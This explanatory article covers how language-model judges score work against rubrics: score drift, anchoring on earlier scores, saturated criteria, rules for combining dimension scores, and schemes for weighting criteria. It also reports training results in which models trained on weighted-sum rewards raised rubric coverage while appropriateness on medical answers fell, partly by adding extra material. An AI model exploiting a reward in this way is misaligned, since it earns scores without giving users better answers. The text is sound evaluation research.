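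Re-scoring a fixed set also catches such changes when they are unannounced. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Score changes for individual essays between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average change over 20 essays is uncertain by roughly 11 to 23 points. That uncertainty is small compared with a 133-point shift, but not with the 19-point shift between the Opus versions, which took about 100 essays to detect. This check needs no new human scores, so it is practical to repeat every round.

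### Earlier scores in the judge's prompt

In a revision loop, software often passes along a piece of work with its history, including its last score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* measured how much an earlier score shifts a judge's own score. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts, with 4 out of 5 as the pass mark. In one condition, they saw only the text and the rubric. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark.

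| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For GPT-4.1, the drop equals 0.67 standard deviations of its scores, a large effect for a number unrelated to the text. The effect averaged about 0.3 points on summaries, creative writing and factual answers but only 0.05 on code reviews. It did not shrink steadily with model size, as it was largest in the smallest Llama and absent in the middle one.

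How low the earlier score was mattered only in some cases. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 went from a 93% probability of giving a 5 to near certainty of giving a 4, with almost no difference between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. Part of the effect may come from describing the text as a revision and stating the attempt number, which the experiment did not fully separate from the earlier score. The experiment also used only low earlier scores, so it can't show whether a high one raises the judge's score.

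In a real loop, a judge affected in this way would keep scoring improved work as if it were close to the last failed draft. Scores would cluster just below the pass mark, and the author might blame the generator or the anchors. Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score does not reliably fix this. On the same summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning, and 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. The warning did remove the average loss of accuracy in a separate task, sorting marketing messages into three categories.

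### Criteria that every output meets

A rubric also becomes less useful over repeated rounds. As the generator improves, more of its outputs earn full credit on the easier criteria, which then no longer distinguish them. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, observed this while training a small model to write video scripts. They counted a criterion as saturated when all eight scripts the model wrote for a request received full marks, and more and more of the original criteria became saturated as training went on. In training with GRPO, a saturated criterion also stops contributing to learning, because it adds the same amount to every script's reward.

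When a criterion saturated, another model compared the eight scripts and wrote a replacement based on a remaining difference between them. For one ghost story, all eight scripts had full marks for including the requested elements, so the new criterion asked whether the story explained its supernatural events. A script whose final reveal accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks, while one that merely called the ghost a fear of failure got none. In the best-performing version of the method, the replacements separated the scripts again in 78% of cases. Tian and colleagues followed 846 replacements into the second pass through the data and found that 24.5% had saturated again.

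Criteria that every output fails separate the outputs no better than criteria that every output passes, but they need different treatment. RARE keeps them because uniformly low scores may indicate something the generator hasn't learned yet. In a rubric used for revision, they are worth rechecking in case the anchor describes a standard that no output could meet.

Small samples make it easy to declare saturation too early. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four of the eight scripts, the false saturation rate was 13.2%, meaning that all four had full marks although one of the others did not. With six scripts, the rate was 4.7%. If a tenth of all outputs fail a criterion, the chance that a sample of $n$ outputs contains no failure is $0.9^n$, which is 43% for eight outputs, 12% for twenty and 4% for thirty. The pilot round would need more summaries before anyone could call accuracy solved.

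A saturated criterion can also become useful again. Tian and colleagues had the model write new scripts for requests whose criteria they had replaced, and scored them on the old criteria. 87% of the scripts earned full marks at the end of the first pass, and 90% did at the end of training. The rest failed requirements that every script had met when the criteria were retired. Some of these failures are to be expected, because all eight scripts in a set can meet a criterion by chance, but it is still safer to keep a saturated criterion as a pass-or-fail check than to delete it.

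Good replacement criteria may become harder to find over successive rounds. In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write both answers and new criteria, and retired a criterion once every answer showed the desired behaviour. Annotators checked whether the criteria collected for 20 medical questions were valid and covered something that neither the original rubric nor the other new criteria did. Between the first and last of four passes through the data, the share that met both conditions fell from 89% to 75% for the smaller model and from 92% to 76% for the larger one.

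## Combining dimension scores into one number

A rubric that produces five dimension scores still has to decide which of two outputs is better overall. That depends on the rule for combining the scores, and different rules can choose different winners. Here are three invented summaries of the same council meeting, with equal weights on all five dimensions:

| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Usefulness | Economy | Balance | Average | Average, if accuracy is at least 3 | Worst dimension |
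|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | Fails | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 |

The average puts A first, although A gets the votes wrong. Requiring at least a 3 for accuracy eliminates A and leaves C ahead. Using the lowest dimension score as the total favours B, which has no serious weakness.

### Whether strength can make up for failure

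The rules differ mainly in whether a high score on one dimension can cancel a failure on another. Rules that allow this are called *compensatory*.

| Rule | Can strength elsewhere make up for a failure? |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes, at a rate set by the weights |
| Minimum thresholds, then an average | Not below a threshold, but yes above it |
| Worst-dimension score | No |
| Weighted tree | Yes, unless a threshold applies to a branch |
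| Overall score from the judge | It depends on how the judge reads the rubric |

In *Ratings and rankings*, a study of composite indices such as university league tables, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out that the ratio of two weights in an average is an exchange rate. With equal weights, one extra point for economy makes up for one lost point of accuracy. Tripling the weight of accuracy drops summary A to last place, with a score of 3.29, but three extra points elsewhere still make up for each lost point of accuracy.

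A threshold sets a minimum score on a dimension, so high scores on other dimensions can't offset the worst failures. But if the minimum is 3, an output with a 3 passes and one with a 2 fails, so inconsistent scoring between the two can decide the whole result. Thresholds therefore suit the few dimensions where a failure makes the output unusable.

The worst-dimension rule prevents a high score on one dimension from offsetting a low score on another, but it also ignores every score except the lowest. Summary C would still get a 2 if its usefulness rose to 5. The rule is also sensitive to noise in the judge's scores. If an output deserves a 4 on every dimension and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of five scores will average about 3.4, and the lowest of ten about 3.2. Adding dimensions therefore lowers the combined score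 even when the output is equally good on all of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares several combining rules by using them to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions. It then measures coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which training did not use and which cover, for instance, whether an emergency referral is stated clearly.

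| How training combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Dimensions in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The same, rewritten and with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rewritten dimension containing everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

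Training on a weighted sum of criteria raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half, and changing the weights didn't help. Grouping the same criteria into a few dimensions, and giving no credit for a dimension unless the answer met all its criteria, recovered about a third of the loss. A *failure clause* describes something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the dimension whatever else the answer contains. Removing these clauses from the rewritten dimensions lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

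Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model can gain most by improving on the criterion it usually misses. Suppose a dimension has three criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. In an equally weighted sum, a small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected score by that increase times a third of the dimension's weight. When all three criteria must be met, the third is replaced by the probability that the model meets the other two, which is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for each easy criterion and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard one.

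Giving each rewritten dimension four levels of credit led to almost the same appropriateness (36.3) as pass-or-fail, and a single overall score did as well as either, so strictness does not seem to have mattered most. In all three versions, the model no longer earns separate credit for each criterion. None came close to the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the dimension scores were still added up, so extra material could still raise the total.

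Putting everything into one dimension is the closest of these tests to a worst-dimension rule. It did as well as any on appropriateness, but in about two thirds of the groups of answers sampled during training, every answer got the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. Letting strong dimensions make up for weak ones can also be desirable. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where breadth is part of the goal, the weighted sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for the rewritten dimensions.

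### A weighted tree

A rubric with hundreds of criteria needs more structure than a list. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. They worked with an author of each paper to write a tree-shaped rubric. The top level might require that the paper's core contributions be reproduced, the next level lists those contributions, and each of those divides into smaller requirements. The tree ends in *leaves*, which the judge marks as pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

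Each requirement above the leaves is scored as the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the final score. A requirement's weight reflects its importance relative to its siblings, not its difficulty. A leaf's share of the final score is therefore the product of its shares at every level. For example, if an experiment has half the weight at the top and 50 equally weighted leaves, each leaf is worth 1% of the final score, while if it has a quarter of the weight and two equally weighted leaves, each is worth 12.5%.

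This structure keeps a part of the work from counting more just because it has more criteria. It also makes weighting easier, since people compare only a few siblings at a time. But a high score on one sibling can still offset a low score on another. An agent can earn credit for code that looks correct, for running it, and for getting results that match the paper, so the total alone doesn't show whether it reproduced any results. Starace and colleagues included the first two kinds of credit so that partial progress would count, though only matching results amount to a replication. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on a version that counted only the code and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

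PaperBench also requires an agent to supply a script that runs its experiments. Without the script, every leaf about execution or results scores zero. This works like a threshold on part of the tree, since good code still earns its own credit but can't make up for the missing script.

### Leaving the total to the judge

In what Gunjal and colleagues call *explicit aggregation*, a formula combines separate verdicts on the criteria. In *implicit aggregation*, a judge reads the criteria and their importance labels, then gives a single score. Their explicit version weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid at 0.9. Two important criteria could therefore outweigh an essential one, as could four optional ones.

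A judge giving an overall score doesn't have to use a weighted average. It can fail an answer for one dangerous sentence, or decide that a missing detail hardly matters for this question. This flexibility may explain why implicit aggregation did best overall for Gunjal and colleagues, and why it matched the rewritten dimensions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But nobody can check which trade-offs the judge made, or whether it made the same ones for every answer. A sensible compromise is to collect the separate scores for diagnosis and also ask for an overall score. When an output's overall score differs greatly from its weighted average, a person should read the output, because either the judge or the weights may be wrong.

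### Nominal and effective weight

A dimension's *nominal weight* is the weight the rubric assigns to it. Nominal weights determine how many points on one dimension offset a point on another, but a dimension's effect on the ranking also depends on how widely its scores vary.

Let the total be $T = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the score on dimension $i$ and has standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the variances of the weighted scores add up, and multiplying a score by $w_i$ multiplies its variance by $w_i^2$. Dimension $i$ therefore causes this share of the variance in the total:

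$$\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}.$$

A dimension's *effective weight* is the share of the variation in the combined score that it causes. Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0. With equal weights, the second causes 1.00/(0.04 + 1.00), or about 96%, of the variation. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it still causes 0.0900/(0.0196 + 0.0900), or about 82%. The weights would have to be about 0.83 and 0.17 for the two to have equal influence, and about 0.88 and 0.12 for the first to cause 70% of the variation.

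The same calculation works for the pilot round of twenty council summaries, if the dimensions are treated as uncorrelated:

| Dimension | Standard deviation | Effective weight, equal nominal weights | Effective weight, accuracy counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.07 | 47% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 0.51 | 11% | 52% |
| Usefulness | 0.66 | 18% | 10% |
| Economy | 0.50 | 10% | 6% |
| Balance | 0.57 | 13% | 7% |

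With equal nominal weights, coverage has over four times the influence of accuracy. Tripling accuracy's weight raises its share of the influence from 11% to 52%, because the formula squares the weight. But 17 of the 20 summaries had full marks for accuracy, so nearly all of that influence comes from the other three, and the 17 would be ranked almost as before.

Correlation changes the shares because dimensions that rise and fall together reinforce each other. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between dimensions $i$ and $j$, the effective weight becomes

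$$e_i = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} w_i w_j\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}.$$

Paruolo and colleagues trace this definition to Stanley and Wang's 1968 work in psychometrics. In the two-dimension example with equal weights, a correlation of 0.5 raises the first dimension's share from 4% to 11%, and much of that share comes from its correlation with the second dimension. At a correlation of −0.5, the share is −7% because the first dimension mostly offsets differences created by the second. Since a negative share of variance is hard to interpret, Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, which equals the squared correlation between a dimension and the total when their relation is linear.

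A university dean, for example, might give equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the two have equal weight in the formula. The effective weights are 23% for publications and 39% each for teaching and administration.

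Changing the nominal weights can't always fix this. If two dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, giving one a weight of zero still leaves it with a squared correlation of 0.81 with the total. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that because of correlations, often no set of non-negative weights could give the dimensions their stated importance.

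Rescaling every dimension to the same standard deviation evens out unequal spreads, but it can also magnify noise when a dimension has little spread because the outputs really are alike. Most of the variation in the balance scores, for instance, may be noise from the judge.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with yes-or-no criteria. The judge's score for each criterion was the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities of "yes" and "no", so criteria on which the judge was confident affected the total more. The researchers used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that meeting any criterion raised the score by the same average amount. With a small judge, Mistral 7B, this rescaling reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. When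 a judge can hardly tell a pass from a failure on a criterion, enlarging its scores also enlarges their errors.

Limiting extreme scores worked better. For each prompt, Fan and colleagues found the middle of the low scores and the middle of the high scores, then moved any score outside that range to the nearer end. This prevented one very confident verdict from deciding the ranking. The shares ranked correctly rose to 77.2% and 16.1%. Mistral 7B scored 52.2 on WritingBench, which runs from 10 to 100, after training with the limited scores, compared with 45.8 after training with the unlimited scores and 43.3 before training.

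### When equal weights are good enough

Two papers on predicting outcomes from several measurements make the classic case for equal weights. Howard Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) argued that replacing estimated weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) added that equal weights can beat estimated ones on new cases, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its random variation. Both arguments depend on the measurements having a similar spread and on people knowing whether higher or lower values are better.

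This is because different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose the right weights for three equally spread dimensions are 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the correlation between the total with those weights and the equally weighted total.

| Correlation between each pair of dimensions | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |

Dimension scores are often positively correlated, so equal weights often work well. They work less well when improving one dimension tends to damage another, as with coverage and economy, or when one dimension matters far more than the rest. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and the correct weights are 10, 1 and 1, the equally weighted total has a correlation of only 0.69 with the correctly weighted total. Even at a correlation of 0.98, two outputs with close scores can swap ranks, which matters if the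 rubric is used to pick a winner.

The argument also applies only partly to rubrics. In prediction, researchers can check weights against an outcome such as later job performance. But a rubric's weights partly reflect its author's values, and no dataset can show that a dangerous medical error should count the same as poor formatting. The argument shows only that equal weights may do little practical harm.

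In an ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained without the rubrics' importance labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, slightly above the 37.2% for the full rubrics. Training with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, so in this case leaving out the minor criteria was worse than leaving out the labels.

### Setting weights by importance

Equal weights can fail badly on individual answers. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer correctly names the capital of France and another gets it wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher.

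Yang and colleagues' method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), has a model compare criteria two at a time. Asking the model for a weight for each criterion would instead require it to consider all the criteria at once and express fine differences as numbers. For each pair, the model picks the criterion that matters more for the given prompt, or answers that neither does. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and ICW records a preference only if the two answers agree.

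Suppose the three criteria for a council summary are that it reports every vote correctly, gives the date of each change and leaves out irrelevant procedure. The model prefers votes to dates, votes to procedure, and dates to procedure. ICW turns each preference into a fixed ratio, here 3, and puts the ratios into a matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&3\\ 1/3&1&3\\ 1/3&1/3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry shows how many times as much weight the row's criterion should get as the column's. The weights come from the matrix's *principal eigenvector*, the set of positive weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix. One can find it by starting with equal weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling them to add up to 1, and repeating. The first round gives 0.538, 0.333 and 0.128, the second gives 0.594, 0.277 and 0.129, and the weights settle at 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135. With these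 weights, a summary that meets only the criterion of reporting the votes correctly scores 0.584, while one that meets only the other two criteria scores 0.416. With equal weights, the first would score 0.333 and the second 0.667.

These ratios don't fit together perfectly. If votes matter three times as much as dates, and dates three times as much as procedure, votes should matter nine times as much as procedure, not three. The method measures such conflicts with

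$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}-K}{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the factor by which the matrix multiplies the final weights. It is 3.136 here, which gives a CI of 0.07. If the model had instead preferred procedure to votes, its preferences would have gone in a circle, the CI would have been 0.67 and the weights would all have been equal. ICW adjusts the CI for the number of criteria. If the result is too high, the model reviews every comparison once with its earlier reasons in view, and ICW keeps the new answers only if they conflict less.

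The test used six benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers against the criteria, and GPT-4.1 set the weights. The table shows the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers set directly by a model | Importance labels | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
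| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

ICW did best on all six benchmarks, but its lead over equal weights was only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, averaging 2.6. Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio and the limit on conflicts separately for each benchmark, which probably helped ICW a little. Weights that a model set directly as numbers did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. Labels such as "essential" and "optional", as Gunjal and colleagues used, beat equal weights on all six, and their average gain was more than half of ICW's.

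The labels are also much cheaper. ICW needs $K(K-1)$ calls to the model, or 90 for ten criteria, and twice that if it has to review them. GPT-4.1 read an average of 40,000 to 186,000 tokens per prompt, depending on the benchmark. However, the same weights apply to every answer to a prompt, so the cost per answer falls as the number of answers grows. Asking for all the comparisons in one call would save money, but it cut accuracy on JudgeBench from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights.

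The choice of judge affected accuracy far more than the weights did. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 0.589 with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge to 0.802 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone with a limited budget should improve the judge before refining the weights.

The gains in training were larger. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on prompts from real chatbot users, then compared their answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. These are the percentages of comparisons won, adjusted for length:

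| Model | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |

ICW beat equal weights by 2.7 to 4.5 points, with the smallest gain for the model that was initially strongest. The 41% improvement that the paper highlights is the weakest model's 6.8-point gain over its untrained version. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final answers, so part of the gain could reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

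Fan and colleagues' results look less favourable to importance weights. Using a benchmark's official weights lowered the share of groups ranked correctly in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. However, the test ranked answers by the number of criteria they met and treated that ranking as correct, which favoured equal weights. Weights learned from labelled examples improved the result in nine of the ten settings, but they require those labels and can overfit them.

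Weights can also reflect things other than importance. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives half the total weight to the criterion introduced most recently in training, and other researchers base weights on a model's errors. Weighting a dimension heavily, for whatever reason, also adds more of the judge's error on that dimension to the total.

### Overlapping criteria

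When criteria overlap, the quality they share gets extra weight that nobody chose. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation meets three criteria that are much the same.

Shen and colleagues correct for this by reducing the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records each criterion's variance and how each pair varies together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, the weights are

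$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}.$$

Multiplying the scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, makes them uncorrelated with equal variance, and the method then weights them equally. This requires judged answers but no human labels. For example, if three criteria have equal variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both, the weights on the original scores are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 instead of a third each.

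Adjusting the weights only partly corrects the double counting. With equal weights, the overlapping pair accounts for 78% of the variation in the total. With the adjusted weights, it accounts for 67%, because each of the three criteria now has an effective weight of one third, so a pair that measures one thing still counts twice. Even as the correlation approaches 1, the pair keeps about 59% of the nominal weight, while a single criterion would have half. Deleting the duplicate is better than reweighting it, which is why Shen and colleagues' method filters out redundant criteria first.

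After that filtering, the adjusted weights still helped in the JudgeBench tests described earlier. Weights set by a model also beat equal weights there, with 72.4% accuracy when GPT-4o was the judge, but did not match the adjusted ones. In training, the model-set weights lost their advantage over equal weights, as these scores on BiGGen-Bench show:

| Model trained | Equal weights | Weights set by a model | Weights adjusted for overlap |
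|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |

Yang and colleagues tested the same correction on their six benchmarks. It beat equal weights on all of them and came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of ICW, although it uses no comparisons of importance. Much of the benefit of better weights may therefore come from counting overlapping criteria less.

Criteria can be correlated without overlapping, though. Accuracy and clarity measure different things, but their scores can be highly correlated, and a halo effect in the judge would strengthen the correlation. The correction would then reduce the weight of both for no good reason. The correlations are also hard to estimate from a few answers. With eight answers and twenty criteria, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the formula can't be used without further assumptions. When a person can see that several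 criteria concern the same quality, it is simpler to group them under one branch of a tree and give that branch a fixed weight.

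## Giving more weight to what a model does badly

A dimension can also get extra weight because the model does badly on it. In the pilot round of council summaries, accuracy averaged 4.80 out of 5 and usefulness 2.40. Accuracy could rise by only 0.2 points and usefulness by 2.6, so feedback should focus on usefulness. *Weakness weighting* therefore gives usefulness more weight in the total score than its importance alone would justify.

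Equal weights already leave more to gain from a weak dimension than a strong one, so the argument needs a correction. With five equally weighted dimensions, perfect accuracy would raise the average total by 0.04 points, and perfect usefulness would raise it by 0.52. Extra weight matters most when improving one dimension lowers the score on another. Suppose a summary can gain a point of usefulness only by adding detail that loses a point of economy. This change leaves the total the same under equal weights, but raises it if usefulness has more weight.

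### Anthropic's web pages

Rajasekaran used weakness weighting in the web page experiment that Anthropic described in March 2026. The four criteria did not count equally:

| Dimension | What the judge looked for | How Claude did by default | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with its own mood | Often bland | More |
| Originality | Deliberate choices, not templates and library defaults | Often bland | More |
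| Craft | Sound spacing, contrast, colour harmony and type hierarchy | Well | Less |
| Functionality | Users can tell what the page does, find the main actions and complete tasks | Well | Less |

Craft was mainly a check for broken fundamentals, which most reasonable pages pass. Claude's usual pages were safe and predictable, and Rajasekaran wanted the weights to push it toward more aesthetic risk. The criteria also penalised generic "AI slop" patterns, so a page with unmodified stock components or purple gradients over white cards failed on originality. The judge's scored examples included detailed breakdowns, which brought its scores closer to Rajasekaran's taste and reduced drift over the 5 to 15 rounds of a run.

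The most striking result came from a request for a Dutch art museum's website. By the ninth round, the generator had a polished, dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways between galleries. Rajasekaran had not seen a leap like this from a single attempt. The weights were supposed to encourage this kind of risk, but the generator was also told to switch styles whenever the current one wasn't working, and that instruction alone could have produced the new design.

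The wording of the criteria had effects Rajasekaran did not foresee. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages converge on a particular look, which works against originality, one of the two dimensions with extra weight. The pages also grew more complex from round to round, though Rajasekaran sometimes preferred an earlier version to the last.

A later version of the system built whole applications. Its judge scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a hard threshold. If any score fell below its threshold, that stage of the work failed and the generator received detailed feedback. Thresholds make sense for software because good design can't make up for a missing function. In one music program from a later run, the judge praised the design but found that the record button captured no sound.

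Anthropic publishes no values for the weights and no comparison of runs with and without them. The penalty, the scored examples, the critiques and the wording of the criteria all pushed the output in the same direction as the weights, so nobody can tell how much the weights contributed. Rajasekaran also warns that every part of such a system assumes something about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Weakness weights rest on one of these assumptions, so they need checking whenever the generator changes.

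### How the weights change the winner

An invented example with Anthropic's four dimensions shows what the weights can do:

| Page | Craft | Functionality | Design quality | Originality | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Page A is competent but bland, while page B is bolder but rougher. They tie under equal weights, and B leads by 0.8 points under the weakness weights.

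The weights also change which revisions raise the total score. With the weakness weights, one point of design quality counts as much as 0.35/0.15, or about 2.3, points of craft. Suppose a revision of page A raises its design score from 2 to 3 but lowers its craft score from 5 to 3. The equally weighted total drops from 3.5 to 3.25, while the weakness-weighted total rises from 2.90 to 2.95. That trade may be good in a design experiment, but it would be bad on a page where people pay their council tax. A minimum craft score could prevent it.

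### A low average and a wide spread

In this example, B wins because the two pages differ on design quality and originality. If every page scored 2 on both, the extra weight would lower all the totals without changing the ranking. A low average shows that the model does badly on a dimension, but the dimension gets its effective weight from how widely scores on it vary between outputs. In the pilot round, usefulness had the lowest average score, but coverage scores varied the most.

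This distinction matters less in a revision loop. If every summary omits the date the parking fee goes up, the judge can still point this out, and the generator can add the date. GRPO doesn't give the model such comments. A criterion that every answer fails cancels out, just as a saturated one does, so the model learns nothing from it, regardless of its weight.

Dimensions with widely spread scores can also cause trouble. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) replaced the weighted mean of the dimension scores with a plain average, and the trained model did 2.65 points worse. The paper attributes the drop to these dimensions, including noisy ones, dominating the average. Its own method puts each dimension's scores on a common scale within the group before averaging them.

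Two families of methods now adjust the weights during training. One gives more weight to criteria that answers fail, and the other to criteria on which answers differ. *CompoWorld* (2026) has a simple version of failure weighting. If a share $p_j$ of the answers meets criterion $j$, its weight is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\lambda + (1-p_j)}{\sum_k [\lambda + (1-p_k)]},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps some weight on criteria that every answer meets. CompoWorld's training runs favoured this rule over equal weights, although its derivation concedes that the learning signal is still zero when every answer fails.

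POW3R, the main method in the other family, starts from the standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, which is largest when half the answers pass. Suppose a group of 16 answers faces four criteria that start with equal weights. The table shows the weights that each rule aims for, with $\lambda = 0$ for failure weighting and POW3R's published settings:

| Answers that meet the criterion | Equal weights | Weighted by failures | POW3R |
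|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 of 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| 8 of 16 | 25% | 21% | 36% |
| 16 of 16 | 25% | 0% | 16% |

Failure weighting gives its largest weight to a criterion that does not separate the answers, so that weight has no effect. Only the two middle criteria separate them. Failure weighting gives the one that few answers meet 1.75 times the weight of the one that splits the answers evenly, while POW3R gives slightly more weight to the one that splits them evenly.

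### Weighting by errors: MetaRubric

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained small models on medical questions and adjusted the weights of the rubric criteria by failure rate after each stage of training. A single criterion applies to too few prompts to give a reliable failure rate, so the method pools criteria into groups. The criteria in a group have the same severity level and the same label, which records whether the requirement changes when one fact in the prompt changes, such as the patient's age.

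The four levels of severity are nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication (something that the answer must avoid), with base weights of 4, 5, 6 and 8. If criterion $k$ has severity $h$ and belongs to group $g$, its weight is

$$w_k = \omega_h \exp(\tau_g),$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight and $\tau_g$ is an adjustment that starts at zero. At the end of a stage, a separate grading pass measures how often up to 96 answers, each to a different prompt, fail the criteria in each group. The adjustment then changes by

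$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + 0.1\,(L_g - \bar{L}),$$

where $L_g$ is the group's failure rate and $\bar{L}$ is the average over all groups.

Suppose answers fail one group of must-have criteria 70% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%. Then $\tau_g$ rises by 0.03, and the group's weight goes from 6 to about 6.18. If the gap stayed the same, the group would reach the upper limit in the seventh stage. The method keeps $\tau_g$ within $\pm\log(6/5)$, so a weight can rise by at most 20% or fall by at most about 17%. It also re-centres the adjustments so that they average zero, which keeps the overall size of the reward steady.

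These limits keep a minor criterion from outranking an essential one. A nice-to-have can reach 4.8 at most, and a must-have can't fall below 5. A should-have could still outweigh a must-have, since it can rise to 6 while the must-have falls to 5, so a further rule keeps the levels in order. That rule applies only among groups with the same label, so a should-have in one group could still outweigh a must-have in another. The paper's example is a penalty for overstated claims that grows from 6 points to 8. This increase of a third exceeds the published limit, so the figures are best read as a rough illustration.

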